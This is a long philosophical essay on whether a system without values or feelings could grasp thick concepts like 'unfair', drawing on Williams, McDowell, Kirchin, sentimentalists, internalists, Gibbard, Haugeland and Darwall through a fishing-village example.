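Supervenience makes Jackson's idea less fanciful than it sounds. In principle, one could list every possible week in the village in full factual detail and mark the weeks in which the owner's share is unfair, and the list would match the concept perfectly. Pryor objects that only someone who already grasps the concept would know which weeks to mark. An outsider who arrived at the same list without that grasp would be in mere "accidental concordance" with the villagers and would still not know why those weeks belong together.

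This objection works against an outsider working alone. A learner that receives the list already marked is better placed, because the people who marked it have supplied the judgement. If it generalises well from thousands of their verdicts, it may sort new cases correctly without contributing any values. Shapelessness would prevent this only if the verdicts were so irregular in their neutral features that no learner could pick up the pattern. People's trouble in stating a pattern is only weak evidence that it can't be learned. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models can predict people's usage.

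Kirchin believes that thick concepts cannot be separated into parts, but he concludes that the argument from shapelessness "does not quite work" and defends his view on other grounds.

The appeal to Wittgenstein raises a further difficulty, which Pryor takes from Gerald Lang. If past cases always fit countless rules, then strictly speaking nobody can predict how a concept will apply, and the villagers are no better off than the outsider. Pryor responds by appealing to justification instead of prediction. Someone who understands "unfair" knows how to defend its use in a new case. A villager can explain why the wedding is like the funeral, whereas an outsider with a marked list can only report that the two weeks have the same mark.

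Pryor's version is more plausible than McDowell's, but weaker. It says that one must understand the villagers' concerns to explain and extend the concept, which is the middle grade of grasp, and it leaves open whether an outsider could do the sorting.

The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen also challenges this view, because he doubts that evaluation is part of the meaning of thick words at all. Someone who has not decided whether chastity is good can apparently still say, truthfully and neutrally, that Isolde is chaste. If praise were part of what "chaste" means, this should sound wrong, but to many speakers it doesn't. Kirchin replies that by the same test even "morally good" would not count as evaluative, since some people reject morality altogether. He adds that anyone who rejects a concept because of its point must first have understood that point.

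This dispute makes less difference to the newcomer to the village than one might expect. Even if "unfair" carries no evaluation in its meaning, and the villagers merely tend to use it when they disapprove, their concerns may still explain why they apply the word to the week of drinking and not to the funeral. The newcomer still has to work out what those concerns are.

### Williams's observer

As Pryor notes, McDowell thinks an outsider can understand a community's attitudes without agreeing with them. Williams made far more of this possibility. He called the ability to understand values one does not share "the ethnographic stance", after the researchers who live among the people they study, and he considered it a basic fact that people have this ability, one that moral philosophers have to respect.

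*Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz 2024) collects what Williams wrote about this stance. An ethnographer who lives in the village can learn to think as the villagers do and work through their decisions in the first person, but the thoughts are not ultimately hers. Her identification with the villagers is "temporary and, as it were, feigned". She might take the phrase "If I were you" seriously and advise the boat owner to leave his fish on the quay this week, then go home to a city where she lives on dividends without any qualms. Queloz compares this with acting: an actor who plays Menelaus, the wronged husband of Helen of Troy, takes on his rage, but it does not become the actor's own.

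Moore distinguishes between an engaged and a disengaged grasp of a thick concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand people who use it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also comfortable with the concept and relies on it in her own thinking and conduct. In these terms, the villagers have an engaged grasp of their "unfair", while the ethnographer has a disengaged one.

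A person can stop judging by a concept and still understand it in part. Suppose the owner's son moves to the city and decides the custom was a swindle. He will stop judging anyone by it but will still know what his old neighbours would say about the wedding. Kirchin quotes Moore's remark that people who have lost a concept through reflection can still have some grasp of it "from without".

Williams reported an idea he had heard from Foot and Iris Murdoch in the 1950s, that one may be unable to pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its "evaluative interest". Kirchin points out that this phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that an ethnographer must sincerely make the same evaluations as the villagers she studies, which would make ethnography nearly impossible. Or it could mean that she must have some more general interest that the concept serves.

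Kirchin defends the more general reading with the example of an anthropologist who already has the concept of taboo. One group she visits has the same concept but applies it to foods and games she considers harmless. Another group has a stranger concept, "schmaboo", which lapses after dark, covers only what physically disabled people do, and carries the death penalty. She need not condemn anything that either group condemns. But she knows what it is to treat some acts as completely unacceptable, and she has concepts of blame and of limits. She can work from these towards "schmaboo" by imagining and pretending.

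Kirchin doubts that an outsider could manage without evaluative concepts of her own. With only concepts like "chair" and "table", she might write down what a friendly member of the group told her, but she could hardly go on with confidence after her informant left. He even suggests that "similar" and "relevant" are evaluative, in which case she could barely begin.

This last suggestion counts less heavily against a system without values than it seems to. Kirchin allows a concept to be evaluative even when the person using it expresses nothing for or against anything. In that sense of "evaluative", a thinker might use evaluative concepts such as "similar" without anything mattering to it.

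### Imagining with no values

Like the anthropologist who learned to use "chaste", the ethnographer draws on her own values when she imagines the outlook behind a concept. She knows what it is like to resent a colleague who does no work and to dread missing a funeral. Her success is therefore not evidence that a thinker with no values could do the same.

The evidence is weaker still for fairness. Williams treated justice as a special case among ethical concepts, partly because we can recognise our own notion of it in those of many older societies. Kirchin thinks the same is true of kindness and bravery. If they are right, an ethnographer is unlikely to arrive in a village without already caring about something like fairness, even if the village's rules about boats are foreign to her.

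There are good reasons to think that imagining an evaluative outlook requires already having some values. David Hume thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. It is much harder to believe that a man blind from birth could imagine it from a table of wavelengths. The ethnographer is like Hume's man, because she fills a gap between concerns she already has. A system to which nothing matters would have no concerns from which to imagine a new one.

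Another reason is that values guide thought. On Queloz's reading of Williams, a person's motivations usually shape what strikes her as important without her having to think about them. Someone who wants people to be treated equally thinks, "Every human being deserves equal consideration," rather than, "I have a desire for equality, so I have a reason to act." Queloz compares motivations to eyes, which make a visual field possible without appearing in it. The villagers' concerns may work like this. The wedding immediately strikes them as a good reason for staying ashore, while the colour of the owner's boots never crosses their minds. A system without values might have all the facts about the week without any of them standing out as important.

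But the ethnographer cannot rely on her own values for this either. They suit decisions about her own life but may mislead her in the village. If she lives on dividends, for example, she may see nothing odd in paying an idle owner. According to Queloz, she therefore needs to understand the villagers' motivations far more explicitly than her own, and has to build a mental model of them. Williams stressed that this depends on knowing a great deal about people and is "not a kind of intuitive telepathy".

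A system without values could apparently learn the same things. It could learn that people grieve if they miss a parent's funeral and may regret missing a daughter's wedding for the rest of their lives. It could notice that the villagers excuse absences for reasons of that sort, and conclude that they will excuse this one. It could use its model to predict which facts stand out to the villagers, so it would not need any facts to stand out to it.

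Someone who thinks that values are necessary could answer that the ethnographer can bring a model of this kind to life only by drawing on her own capacity for caring, much as an actor playing Menelaus draws on his own temper. Williams did speak of "sympathetic understanding", which Queloz explains as feeling one's way into another perspective until one resonates with its concerns. A system without values would then be like an actor who has never been angry, jealous or ashamed offstage, and who might therefore be unable to play anybody.

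Perhaps a thinker with no concerns of her own could still feign them. Forgery requires that real banknotes exist, but the forger need not own any. Similarly, feigned concern requires real concern to copy, but that concern can belong to the villagers. The ethnographer's feigned concerns guide her judgements without becoming her own. This suggests that she is guided by what the villagers' concerns lead them to notice, excuse and resent. A thinker might reproduce all of these patterns without caring about anything herself.

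One could object that a system which reproduced the villagers' concerns faithfully enough would simply have those concerns. This is not true in general if Williams is right that the ethnographer can think as the villagers do without acquiring their values. But her borrowed concerns remain borrowed because she has others, which guide her again when she goes home. If a system had no others, and the borrowed ones came to direct its actions as well as its predictions, it would be hard to keep calling them feigned.

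Even if the system only models the concerns without sharing them, the arguments so far give no strong reason to think that it must fail at sorting cases or explaining the villagers' verdicts. Hume's example suggests that the system would lack something, but someone who can't picture blue could still learn which things are blue and why painters choose it.

A case that the villagers have not settled is a harder test. Suppose a film company offers to hire the boat for a week, and the crew will be paid but will catch no fish. The villagers argue for days about whether the owner should get his usual share of the money, asking one another what the custom was for, and until they finish there is no verdict to predict. The ethnographer can join in by thinking as they do, and she may even find the solution that they accept. A system without values might find it too, by working out from its model which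 proposal best fits everything the villagers care about. But it could not care whether the proposal was fair, and that is a failure to grasp fairness only if caring, or something like it, is part of the concept.

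## The view that feeling, wanting or planning is part of the concept

A villager who thinks it would be unfair to give the boat's owner his full share of the film company's money is usually bothered by the idea, wants to prevent it and plans to vote against it. A system without values might reach the same verdict, but it would not feel, want or plan anything. Sentimentalists hold that judging something unfair involves a feeling, or at least a thought about one. Internalists link moral judgment to wanting, and the philosophers Allan Gibbard and Ralph Wedgwood link it to planning. If any of these views is right, a system could predict the villagers' decision perfectly without judging the share unfair.

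### Feeling resentment and thinking it fitting

According to the philosopher Jesse Prinz, to believe that something is wrong is to have a sentiment against it. He defines a sentiment as a lasting disposition to have certain emotions, such as anger when somebody else does it and guilt when you do it yourself. On this view, the judge who calls the burglar's four-year sentence unfair must be disposed to get angry about such sentences, and a thinker incapable of anger or guilt could repeat her words but not share her belief.

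People often judge fairness calmly. By her fortieth sentencing appeal of the month, the judge may feel nothing but tiredness. Prinz can explain this, because a disposition doesn't always show, just as a glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf. He has more trouble explaining people whose feelings oppose their judgments. Suppose Ben resents the 60/20 split whenever he thinks of it, but concludes after counting the hours that it is fair. He doesn't resent the 40/40 split, although he believes it would cheat Ana. If judging a split unfair were just being disposed to resent it, Ben would judge the 60/20 split unfair but not the 40/40 split, which is the opposite of what he believes.

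Philosophers call emotions like Ben's "recalcitrant". Another example is the fear of a passenger who believes flying is safe. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who discuss such emotions in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)* (2010), helped to develop a more flexible view, neo-sentimentalism. On this view, to judge that something has a certain value is to think that a certain emotion towards it would be fitting, whether or not one feels it. Sedgwick, in *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation*, applies this to moral wrongness, so that judging an act wrong is equivalent to believing that guilt would be fitting. The parallel claim about unfairness is that to judge a split unfair is to think that resentment would fit it. Ben can then consistently resent the 60/20 split and judge it fair, because he thinks his resentment is misplaced.

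Whether a feeling is "fitting" in the narrow sense used here doesn't depend on whether it is moral, admirable or wise to feel it. A racist joke may be funny even though it would be wrong to laugh. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Guilt does not fit what he did, but we admire him for feeling it. Resenting a split might be unwise for Ben if it would end a friendship, but the split could still be unfair.

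Neo-sentimentalism accounts well for calm judgments, but it weakens the case that a system without values cannot grasp these concepts. It requires a thinker only to have thoughts about feelings, while Prinz requires the feelings themselves. The system might know how resentment differs from envy and when people consider resentment justified. To exclude the system, a neo-sentimentalist has to add that understanding resentment requires having felt something.

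Kriegel, in *Moral Judgment and the Content-Attitude Distinction*, argues instead that there are two kinds of moral judgment. Some judgments are moral because of their content, such as the belief that genocide is wrong, and others because of the attitude they involve, such as indignation. The tired judge's verdict would be of the first kind, and the outburst of the child with a small slice would be of the second. If Kriegel is right, a system without feelings can't feel indignation, but nothing yet shows that it can't believe a court's sentence is unfair.

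Another kind of sentimentalism concerns moral facts rather than judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* discusses whether an action's wrongness might depend on how people respond to it, as the disgustingness of rotten food does. Even if unfairness is like this, someone may not need to have the response to recognise what is unfair, just as a health inspector with no sense of smell can learn which food is disgusting.

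### Does resentment explain unfairness?

Resentment differs from annoyance because a resentful person thinks that someone has wronged her. If Ben has to think that a split treats him unfairly before he can resent it, resentment cannot explain what unfairness is. In *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, Deonna and Teroni regard this as one of two pressing problems for any account that analyses value in terms of fitting attitudes. The attitudes must clarify our value concepts without presupposing that we have already mastered them.

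A sentimentalist might replace resentment with the simpler anger of a small child. But people also feel simple anger at a stuck drawer, or on losing a fair race, so she would have to say which anger shows that something is unfair. Or she could accept the circularity and say that people learn the concepts of resentment and unfairness together. She would no longer be explaining unfairness through something more basic, but she could still be right that nobody has one concept without the other.

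D'Arms and Jacobson themselves think the prominent sentimentalist theories of morality fail. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they deny that being wrong is equivalent to meriting guilt. They confine their own theory to what they call sentimentalist values, and hold that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without mentioning human responses. Berker challenges this claim in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025) and asks why they draw the boundary there. Wherever the boundary belongs, fairness is a poor candidate for a sentimentalist value, because Broome's account of fairness in terms of claims mentions no emotion, whereas it is hard to say what makes things funny without mentioning amusement.

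Oliver-Skuse (2017) offers a more modest version in *Not quite neo-sentimentalism*. He proposes that to possess certain evaluative concepts, one must be rationally compelled to form evaluative beliefs in response to certain emotions. This approach borrows from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who explained concepts by what a thinker must do to possess them. To possess the concept "and", for instance, one must find it compelling to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet". Oliver-Skuse rejects the idea that any evaluative concept is identical to a concept of an emotion's being fitting.

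If "unfair" is one of these concepts, Ben's resentment puts rational pressure on him to believe that the split is unfair, though he may resist if he suspects that he is biased. If the condition requires actual responses, a thinker that never resents anything lacks the concept. If it requires only that the thinker *would* form the belief on feeling resentment, such a thinker might meet it without feeling anything, just as a chess player can know the rule for a capture she has never had the chance to make. The condition therefore excludes a system without feelings only if it requires actual responses, and that requirement needs a separate argument.

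### Blaiklock on emotional experience

The philosopher Peter Goldie imagined Irene, an ice scientist who has led such a sheltered life that she has never been afraid. She knows exactly when ice will break, and she knows that dangerous ice merits fear. One day she is out on the ice and feels fear for the first time. Goldie thought that she would then understand in a new way what it is for ice to be dangerous. If he is right, someone who had never resented anything might lack a similar understanding of "unfair".

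Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, thinks that this goes too far. A person who has never lost anyone may come to understand grief by imagining such a loss, with the help of other emotions she has had. But Blaiklock argues that a creature with no emotional experience at all would have nothing to imagine with, and would lack an important understanding of every evaluative concept his argument covers. His argument has three main steps:

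1. Valuing something involves being emotionally vulnerable to it.
2. So having emotions teaches us what it is like to value something.
3. Knowing what it is like to value something makes it intelligible *why* an emotion is appropriate, and not merely *that* it is.

The argument starts with Samuel Scheffler, who believes that bird-watching is valuable but does not value it himself. He isn't excited to see a rare bird or disappointed to miss one. To show what a creature without emotions would lack, Blaiklock uses an example from Deonna and Teroni, who imagine such a creature learning evaluative words by watching people. It correctly calls films terrifying and actions brave. Blaiklock allows that the creature may even know that shame is appropriate to shameful acts, but thinks it could know this only as a brute fact about how people behave. It would resemble an economist who can explain how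 football affects productivity but has no idea why anyone wants to win.

The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what valuing is like to seeing why an emotion is appropriate. Blaiklock supports this step with Deonna and Teroni's theory that an emotion is a felt readiness to act. In fear we feel ready to neutralise a threat, and in anger we feel ready for hostility. This is supposed to show why fear suits what is fearsome and not what is joyful. But someone who has never felt afraid can understand just as well why it makes sense to neutralise a charging dog and not a birthday party, because the explanation depends on what the readiness is for, not on how it feels.

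The same goes for resentment. Someone could explain to the creature that Ben did the work and another person took the pay, and that resentment makes people protest and refuse to accept such treatment again. A child given a small slice knows exactly what resentment is like but can explain almost nothing about it. The creature would learn more from the explanation about why resentment is appropriate than the child learns from the feeling alone.

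Blaiklock could answer that the explanation takes for granted that some things are worth protecting, and that the creature knows this only from other people. Nothing has ever mattered to the creature itself. It does lack something, but it is less clear that its grasp of fairness is incomplete. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being could know everything about pain except how it feels. It would know that people want pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler says that nobody possesses every aspect of a concept, and that this being would know enough to work out its obligations.

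The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a thinker without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that detects the colour of whatever she touches. Rodogno thinks she could not grasp the connections between colours and moods. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and work out for herself that red might suggest anger because of its associations with fire and blood. Semler also lists equality, along with democracy and subtraction, among the concepts for which feelings are irrelevant. That is right for the equality that the Gini coefficient measures, but less obviously right for the equality of two people when neither may dominate the other.

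Blaiklock himself doubts that a creature without emotions could learn our evaluative words. Curiosity seems to involve emotion, so such a creature would have no interest in watching anybody and would probably lie in a stupor. He thinks Data, the supposedly emotionless android in *Star Trek*, has interests and concerns after all. If he is right, feeling may be necessary for learning about fairness in the way people do. But it would be just as necessary for learning about anything else, so this does not make feeling part of the concept of fairness.

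Blaiklock accepts that the creature has a "theoretical understanding" that may be enough to apply the concepts correctly. His argument is therefore relevant mainly to the highest grade of grasp, which is appreciating why a concept matters. Even at that grade, it covers only concepts that apply exactly when some emotion is appropriate, and D'Arms and Jacobson give reason to doubt that moral wrongness is one of them.

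### Judging and wanting

Perhaps motivation matters more than feeling. According to the plain form of internalism, anyone who judges that it would be wrong or unfair for her to do something has at least some motivation not to do it. Judging against one's own wishes is not a counterexample, because the motivation may be weak. If Ben judges that 40/40 would cheat Ana but takes 40 anyway because he needs the money, the internalist only has to say that he was a little reluctant.

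Depression is a better counterexample. Suppose a woman learns that her brother has tricked their sister out of half an inheritance. She knows that this was unfair and that it would be wrong to keep silent when one phone call would put it right. A month ago she would have called at once, but now she is severely depressed and feels no motivation to call. It is hard to believe that she has lost the concept of unfairness in that month.

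Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) defends a form of internalism that allows for the depressed woman. Smith holds that someone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, meaning that her motivations don't match her judgment. On this view, the depressed woman still makes the judgment, but her illness keeps it from motivating her as it usually would.

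Smith's main argument concerns people who change their minds about what is right. Suppose a good woman intends to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the other. She will normally now want to do so. Smith's explanation is that to judge an act right is to believe that one would want it done if one were fully rational, and rational people come to want what they believe they would want. An externalist, who denies that judgment and motivation are necessarily tied, would most obviously explain the change by saying that she already wanted to do whatever was right. Smith thinks this turns morality into a fetish, because good people care directly about their friends and about fairness, not just about doing whatever happens to be right.

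Smith's charge of fetishism is too harsh. Before Ben has counted the hours, he may sincerely want to be fair without knowing which split is fair. That desire makes him count, and it is not a fetish. He can also care about Ana. So the externalist can explain why a good person's motivation follows her judgment, and Smith's argument does not show that the judgment itself must supply that motivation.

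Smith's form of internalism is easier for a thinker to satisfy than the plain form. The plain form implies that a system that is never moved by anything makes no moral judgments. Smith allows that a judgment can fail to move someone if she is irrational, so such a system might be a thoroughly irrational judge. An internalist could object that a judgment counts as failing to move someone only if such judgments normally succeed. Without that normal success, the system looks less like a slow clock than like a box with painted hands, which is not a clock at all. Some internalists look for the normal success in the community as a whole rather than in each thinker, which would make it easier for the system to qualify as a moral judge.

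### The missionary and the twins

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare gave a reason to explain a concept's meaning by its role in planning rather than by the features of the things people apply it to. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a phrase book that translates one of their words as "good". He calls people good if they are meek and gentle, while the cannibals use their word for people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. If each word meant the features that lead its users to apply it, the missionary and the cannibals would be talking about different things, and the phrase book would be wrong. But they seem to disagree, because the cannibals commend the people he condemns. The translation is correct because both sides use their word to commend.

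Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons later used a similar idea to argue against the philosopher Richard Boyd. On Boyd's theory, a moral word refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it, much as "water" refers to H₂O. They modelled their argument on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, which *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes. On a distant planet called Twin Earth, the clear liquid that people drink is XYZ, a different substance from H₂O. Our word "water" refers to H₂O and theirs refers to XYZ, so if we say that water is H₂O and they say that it isn't, we aren't contradicting each other.

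Horgan and Timmons ask us to imagine a Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to assess conduct and decide how to act. Suppose the consequences of actions regulate our use of these words, while rules of the kind Kant favoured regulate theirs. On Boyd's theory, their "right" would refer to a different property from ours, so we could not disagree with them about what is right. But *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) reports the intuition that we are disagreeing with our Kantian counterparts and "not merely speaking past one another". The two planets share the role these words play in guiding choice.

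Horgan and Timmons also suppose that the twins feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. If their words still mean the same as ours, people can share a moral concept without sharing the same pattern of feelings. This favors the planning accounts over sentimentalism.

The argument depends heavily on intuitions, which the philosopher Jorn Sonderholm has tried to debunk. Horgan and Timmons defend the argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. A simpler worry is that people can disagree without using any word in the same sense. If Ana says, "Let's work on Sunday," and Ben says, "I'm staying in bed on Sunday," they disagree about what to do. We and the twins might disagree in this way even if "right" referred to different things on the two planets. So the thought experiment shows that moral words are closely connected with decisions, but it doesn't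 prove that this connection fixes what they mean.

The missionary example also works better for thin words like "good" than for "fair". Suppose the cannibals used a word to commend things and to decide what to do, but applied it to roasting meat well and running fast. The missionary could translate it as "good" but not as "fair", because a word for fairness has to concern what people get or how others treat them. So the role of "fair" in guiding choice is at most part of its meaning.

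### Concepts as parts of plans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard holds that to think something is the thing to do is to plan to do it. Such plans can cover situations one will never face. I can plan what to do if I am Caesar at the Rubicon, and the judge can plan what sentence to pass if she is the court that sent the burglar to prison for four years. As an expressivist, Gibbard explains moral words by the states of mind they express, in this case plans.

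Wedgwood believes that normative judgments are ordinary beliefs, which can be true or false, but he explains normative concepts by their role in reasoning. Roughly, someone who accepts "I ought to return the money" is committed to planning to return it. "Ought" refers to whatever would make such commitments correct. If she accepts the judgment but plans to keep the money, she still has the concept but is being irrational, like someone who accepts two premises and refuses the obvious conclusion.

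Both accounts fit calm judgments well, since a person can plan without feeling anything in particular. They also fit judgments that go against one's own wishes. For example, Ben can plan to hand over 20 of his 40 while wishing he could keep all 40.

Gibbard faces a well-known difficulty with sentences like "If the split is unfair, Ben will complain." Someone who says this is not planning anything. But "unfair" must mean the same here as in "The split is unfair," or we could not combine the two sentences to conclude that Ben will complain. Gibbard answers that we understand such sentences by the combinations of facts and plans they rule out. If "unfair" meant only "to be avoided," the first sentence would rule out planning to avoid the split while believing that Ben will keep quiet. So a thinker must understand planning to understand the sentence, even when it is not planning anything.

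Fairness creates a different problem, because someone can judge an act unfair and do it anyway without seeming irrational. Suppose a ship is sinking, and the fair way to fill the last lifeboat would be to draw lots. There is no time, so the captain waves aboard whoever is nearest, though he thinks this is unfair to the passengers at the far end. Judging something unfair therefore can't be the same as planning to avoid it. A planning theorist could reply that the captain plans to give unfairness some weight, since he would have drawn lots with ten more minutes. This is plausible, but it makes the role of "unfair" harder to define than that of "ought".

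A thinker could also plan what to feel. In his earlier work, Gibbard held that an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to feel angry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* counts both this view and the more realist theories of McDowell and David Wiggins as fitting-attitude theories, and describes their differences as less significant than their similarities. With plans about feelings, the captain could think that the passengers he leaves behind have reason to resent what he does, and still plan to do it. But this again raises the question of whether a thinker without feelings can understand resentment, and the worry that resentment presupposes unfairness.

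### A planner that feels nothing

Suppose the fishing village asks a stranger to divide the catch. The stranger intends to divide it fairly, changes the shares after hearing about the funeral, refuses bribes and plans for next year, but has never felt anything. Does it grasp what fairness is?

The stranger qualifies if planning is what matters, and may also satisfy internalism, depending on what a desire is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The stranger has desires in this sense. *Artificial Persons* (2026) uses the same idea to argue that a being without sentience could have an effective desire to act from principles of justice. It lists Smith among those who do not treat feeling as part of desire, and Galen Strawson among those who do.

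Semler supports Smith with an everyday example. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard need not feel any desire for it. A defender of Strawson could reply that she wants the marker only as a means, and that a chain of means must end in something she has feelings about. Semler doubts this, because the teacher's deeper desire to share her knowledge may also lack feeling. People do pursue abstract aims for years without feeling much about them from day to day, but it is hard to tell from human examples whether someone who had never felt anything could do the same.

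Whether the stranger has values depends on the same dispute. If lasting, organised pursuit of an aim is enough for having values, the stranger values fairness, and planning accounts imply that a thinker needs values of this sort to grasp what it ought to do. If values require feeling, the stranger has none, and planning accounts imply that a thinker can grasp normative concepts without values.

A different case is a system without values that works out plans but adopts none, as a travel agent can plan a honeymoon without intending to go. It could work out what the captain should do given his aims, or what the village should do given its customs, but would never settle on doing anything itself. If grasping "ought" requires making up one's own mind about what to do, this system does not grasp it. Any thinker has to decide what to think about next, and so arguably makes plans of a kind, but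 decisions about one's own reasoning do not give "unfair" the influence over how one treats people that the missionary and the cannibals were supposed to share.

### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland went further than any of these accounts. He complained that computers "don't give a damn", and he thought this prevents them from understanding language at all. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that, for Haugeland, we follow some stories only because we know what it is for guilt, shame or embarrassment to diminish a person's sense of self. Someone translating an embarrassing story into German has to see why it is embarrassing. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) revives the idea, arguing that any understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility.

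If understanding a concept always requires caring, this applies to "triangle" too. A system that proved every theorem in Euclid, found mistakes in other people's proofs and recognised triangles in roof trusses would still not understand what a triangle is, because it did not care. This is hard to accept. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* points out that people readily say that calculators add and subtract, although calculators have no emotions. Adding may take less than understanding, but a system that can explain and extend a proof does far more than a calculator. If it still doesn't grasp "triangle", then we learn nothing about fairness in particular from its failure to grasp "unfair".

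A defender of Haugeland could accept this consequence and reply that perhaps nobody applies a concept unless she cares about applying it correctly. On this view, a system that doesn't care whether its answers are right or wrong is only producing marks. A thinker must indeed treat errors as errors, but it can do so by checking its proofs and correcting them, and it is unclear what minding the errors would add. *Haugeland's understanding* opposes the "additive" picture, on which caring is added to an understanding that thinkers could have without it. To make the alternative convincing for triangles, a defender would have to identify something about triangles that an uncaring geometer would miss.

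Haugeland's own examples support a narrower claim. It is much more plausible that someone who gives a damn about nothing will miss the point of an embarrassing story than the point of a proof. But understanding embarrassment also takes more than caring. The solitary islander cares a great deal about its food and shelter, but the story might baffle it too, because it has never had anyone to be embarrassed in front of.

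## The view that one needs a place among others

The islander feels and plans, so sentimentalists and planning theorists have no obvious reason to deny that it could grasp fairness. According to a third answer, the fact that it has always lived alone matters more than anything it feels or plans. On this view, a thinker can grasp fairness or desert only if it has a standpoint, so that others can wrong it and it can wrong them.

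The claim applies only to relational concepts. The islander can be brave in a storm and may understand bravery perfectly well. But unfairness is something people do to one another. On Anderson's account, equality is also a matter of how people treat each other, and Feinberg connected desert with gratitude and resentment. If the third answer is right, the islander could master "brave" but not "unfair". A system with no standpoint would fail to master "unfair" for the same reason, whether or not it had values.

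The best material for defending this view comes from the philosophers Stephen Darwall and P. F. Strawson, although neither asked what a thinker without a standpoint could understand.

### Reasons that refer to the person who has them

If Ana has promised to bring the tools, she has a reason to bring them that Carla, a stranger, does not. Philosophers call a reason like Ana's "agent-relative" because a full statement of it refers back to the person who has it. Ana's reason is that *she* promised. A full statement of an "agent-neutral" reason contains no such reference.

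Thomas Nagel drew this distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), and Derek Parfit later supplied the current names. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains, Nagel thought that every reason falls under a general principle of roughly this form:

For every person p and every act A, if A has feature R, then p has a reason to promote A.

The reason is agent-relative if the description of R mentions p, and agent-neutral otherwise. The encyclopedia's example is phoning a friend to make her happy. If all that counts is that the call will make *someone* happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and p would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally. But if it counts that the call will make *p's friend* happy, the description mentions p and the reason is agent-relative.

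Ana's reason to pay Ben his share is also agent-relative, because it is that *she* owes him the money. Someone who neither owes nor is owed anything could still understand such reasons, because Nagel's formula states everybody's agent-relative reasons at once, with the letter p where each person would say "I". A thinker who has never made a promise could understand that everyone who makes one has a reason to keep it. These reasons also don't have to come from the agent's values. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, notes that some philosophers use "agent-relative" for reasons that do, but that a promise gives the person who made it a reason whatever she prefers.

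The formula does leave out which p one is. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had known that someone was making a mess, but he checked his own bag only when he thought, "*I* am making a mess." Similarly, if Ana had forgotten signing a contract, she might know that whoever signed it owes Ben 20 and still not pay him.

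So a thinker needs an "I" to act on an agent-relative reason. Buckland, in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, even redraws the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons according to whether a reason contains an "indexical" relationship between the agent and the object of moral concern. ("I", "here" and "now" are indexical words, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when.) But when Ana remembers that she is the one who signed, she learns something about her own situation without learning anything new about what a debt is.

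### Darwall on demands

Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could give him a reason to move by getting him to see that you are in pain, perhaps with a whimper. That reason would be agent-neutral, because anyone able to relieve your pain would have it. Or you could demand that he get off. If he accepts your demand, he also accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you may complain if he stays. Darwall calls this second kind of reason "second-personal". It depends on relations of authority and accountability between people, and therefore on one person being able to address the reason to another.

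Darwall thinks nobody can explain these reasons in other terms. He defines authority over someone, responsibility to someone, valid demands and second-personal reasons in terms of one another, and he holds that a conclusion containing any of these notions cannot follow from premises that contain none of them. If he is right, someone who knew everything about what Ana and Ben have, want and suffer could not deduce from it that Ana owes Ben anything.

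Darwall imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on people's feet. The man thinks he has the strongest possible reason to do this, but denies that anybody has the authority to demand it of him. According to Darwall, this man respects a rule but not the people it protects. He cannot consistently believe that anyone has a right not to be stepped on by him, or even that he is morally obligated to avoid it. He treats the rule much as we treat the rules of logic, since contradicting yourself is a mistake but ordinarily nobody has the standing to demand that you stop.

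A system could follow rules of fairness by dividing every sum exactly as the claims require, yet treat a wrong division as an error like a wrong total, with no idea that it had cheated somebody. On Broome's account, fairness is about what people owe one another, so this system would be missing a central part of the concept.

But the man's mistake is that he denies other people's authority, not that he has none himself. Darwall's argument shows that anyone who understands "owe" must understand what it is for one person to have authority to make demands of another, but it doesn't show that the thinker must have such authority. Similarly, one has to understand marriage and death to understand "widow", but a bachelor can decide who should receive a widow's pension. Darwall also allows that moral sceptics can accept his analysis, such as David Hume's "sensible knave", who takes advantage of honest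 people when he can get away with it. The knave can agree that morality involves demands but deny that their authority is genuine. However, he isn't an example of a thinker without a standpoint, because somebody could steal his purse.

A defender of the third answer might appeal instead to what people commit themselves to by making demands. When a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, she claims an authority that he lacks. But she would also blame him for disobeying, which implies that he should be able to see for himself that he was at fault. Darwall concludes that she must regard the private as having the authority to make the demand of himself, because otherwise she would only be threatening him. Similarly, Korsgaard writes in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007) that someone who issues a demand as a reason is committed to sharing something normative with the person she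 addresses.

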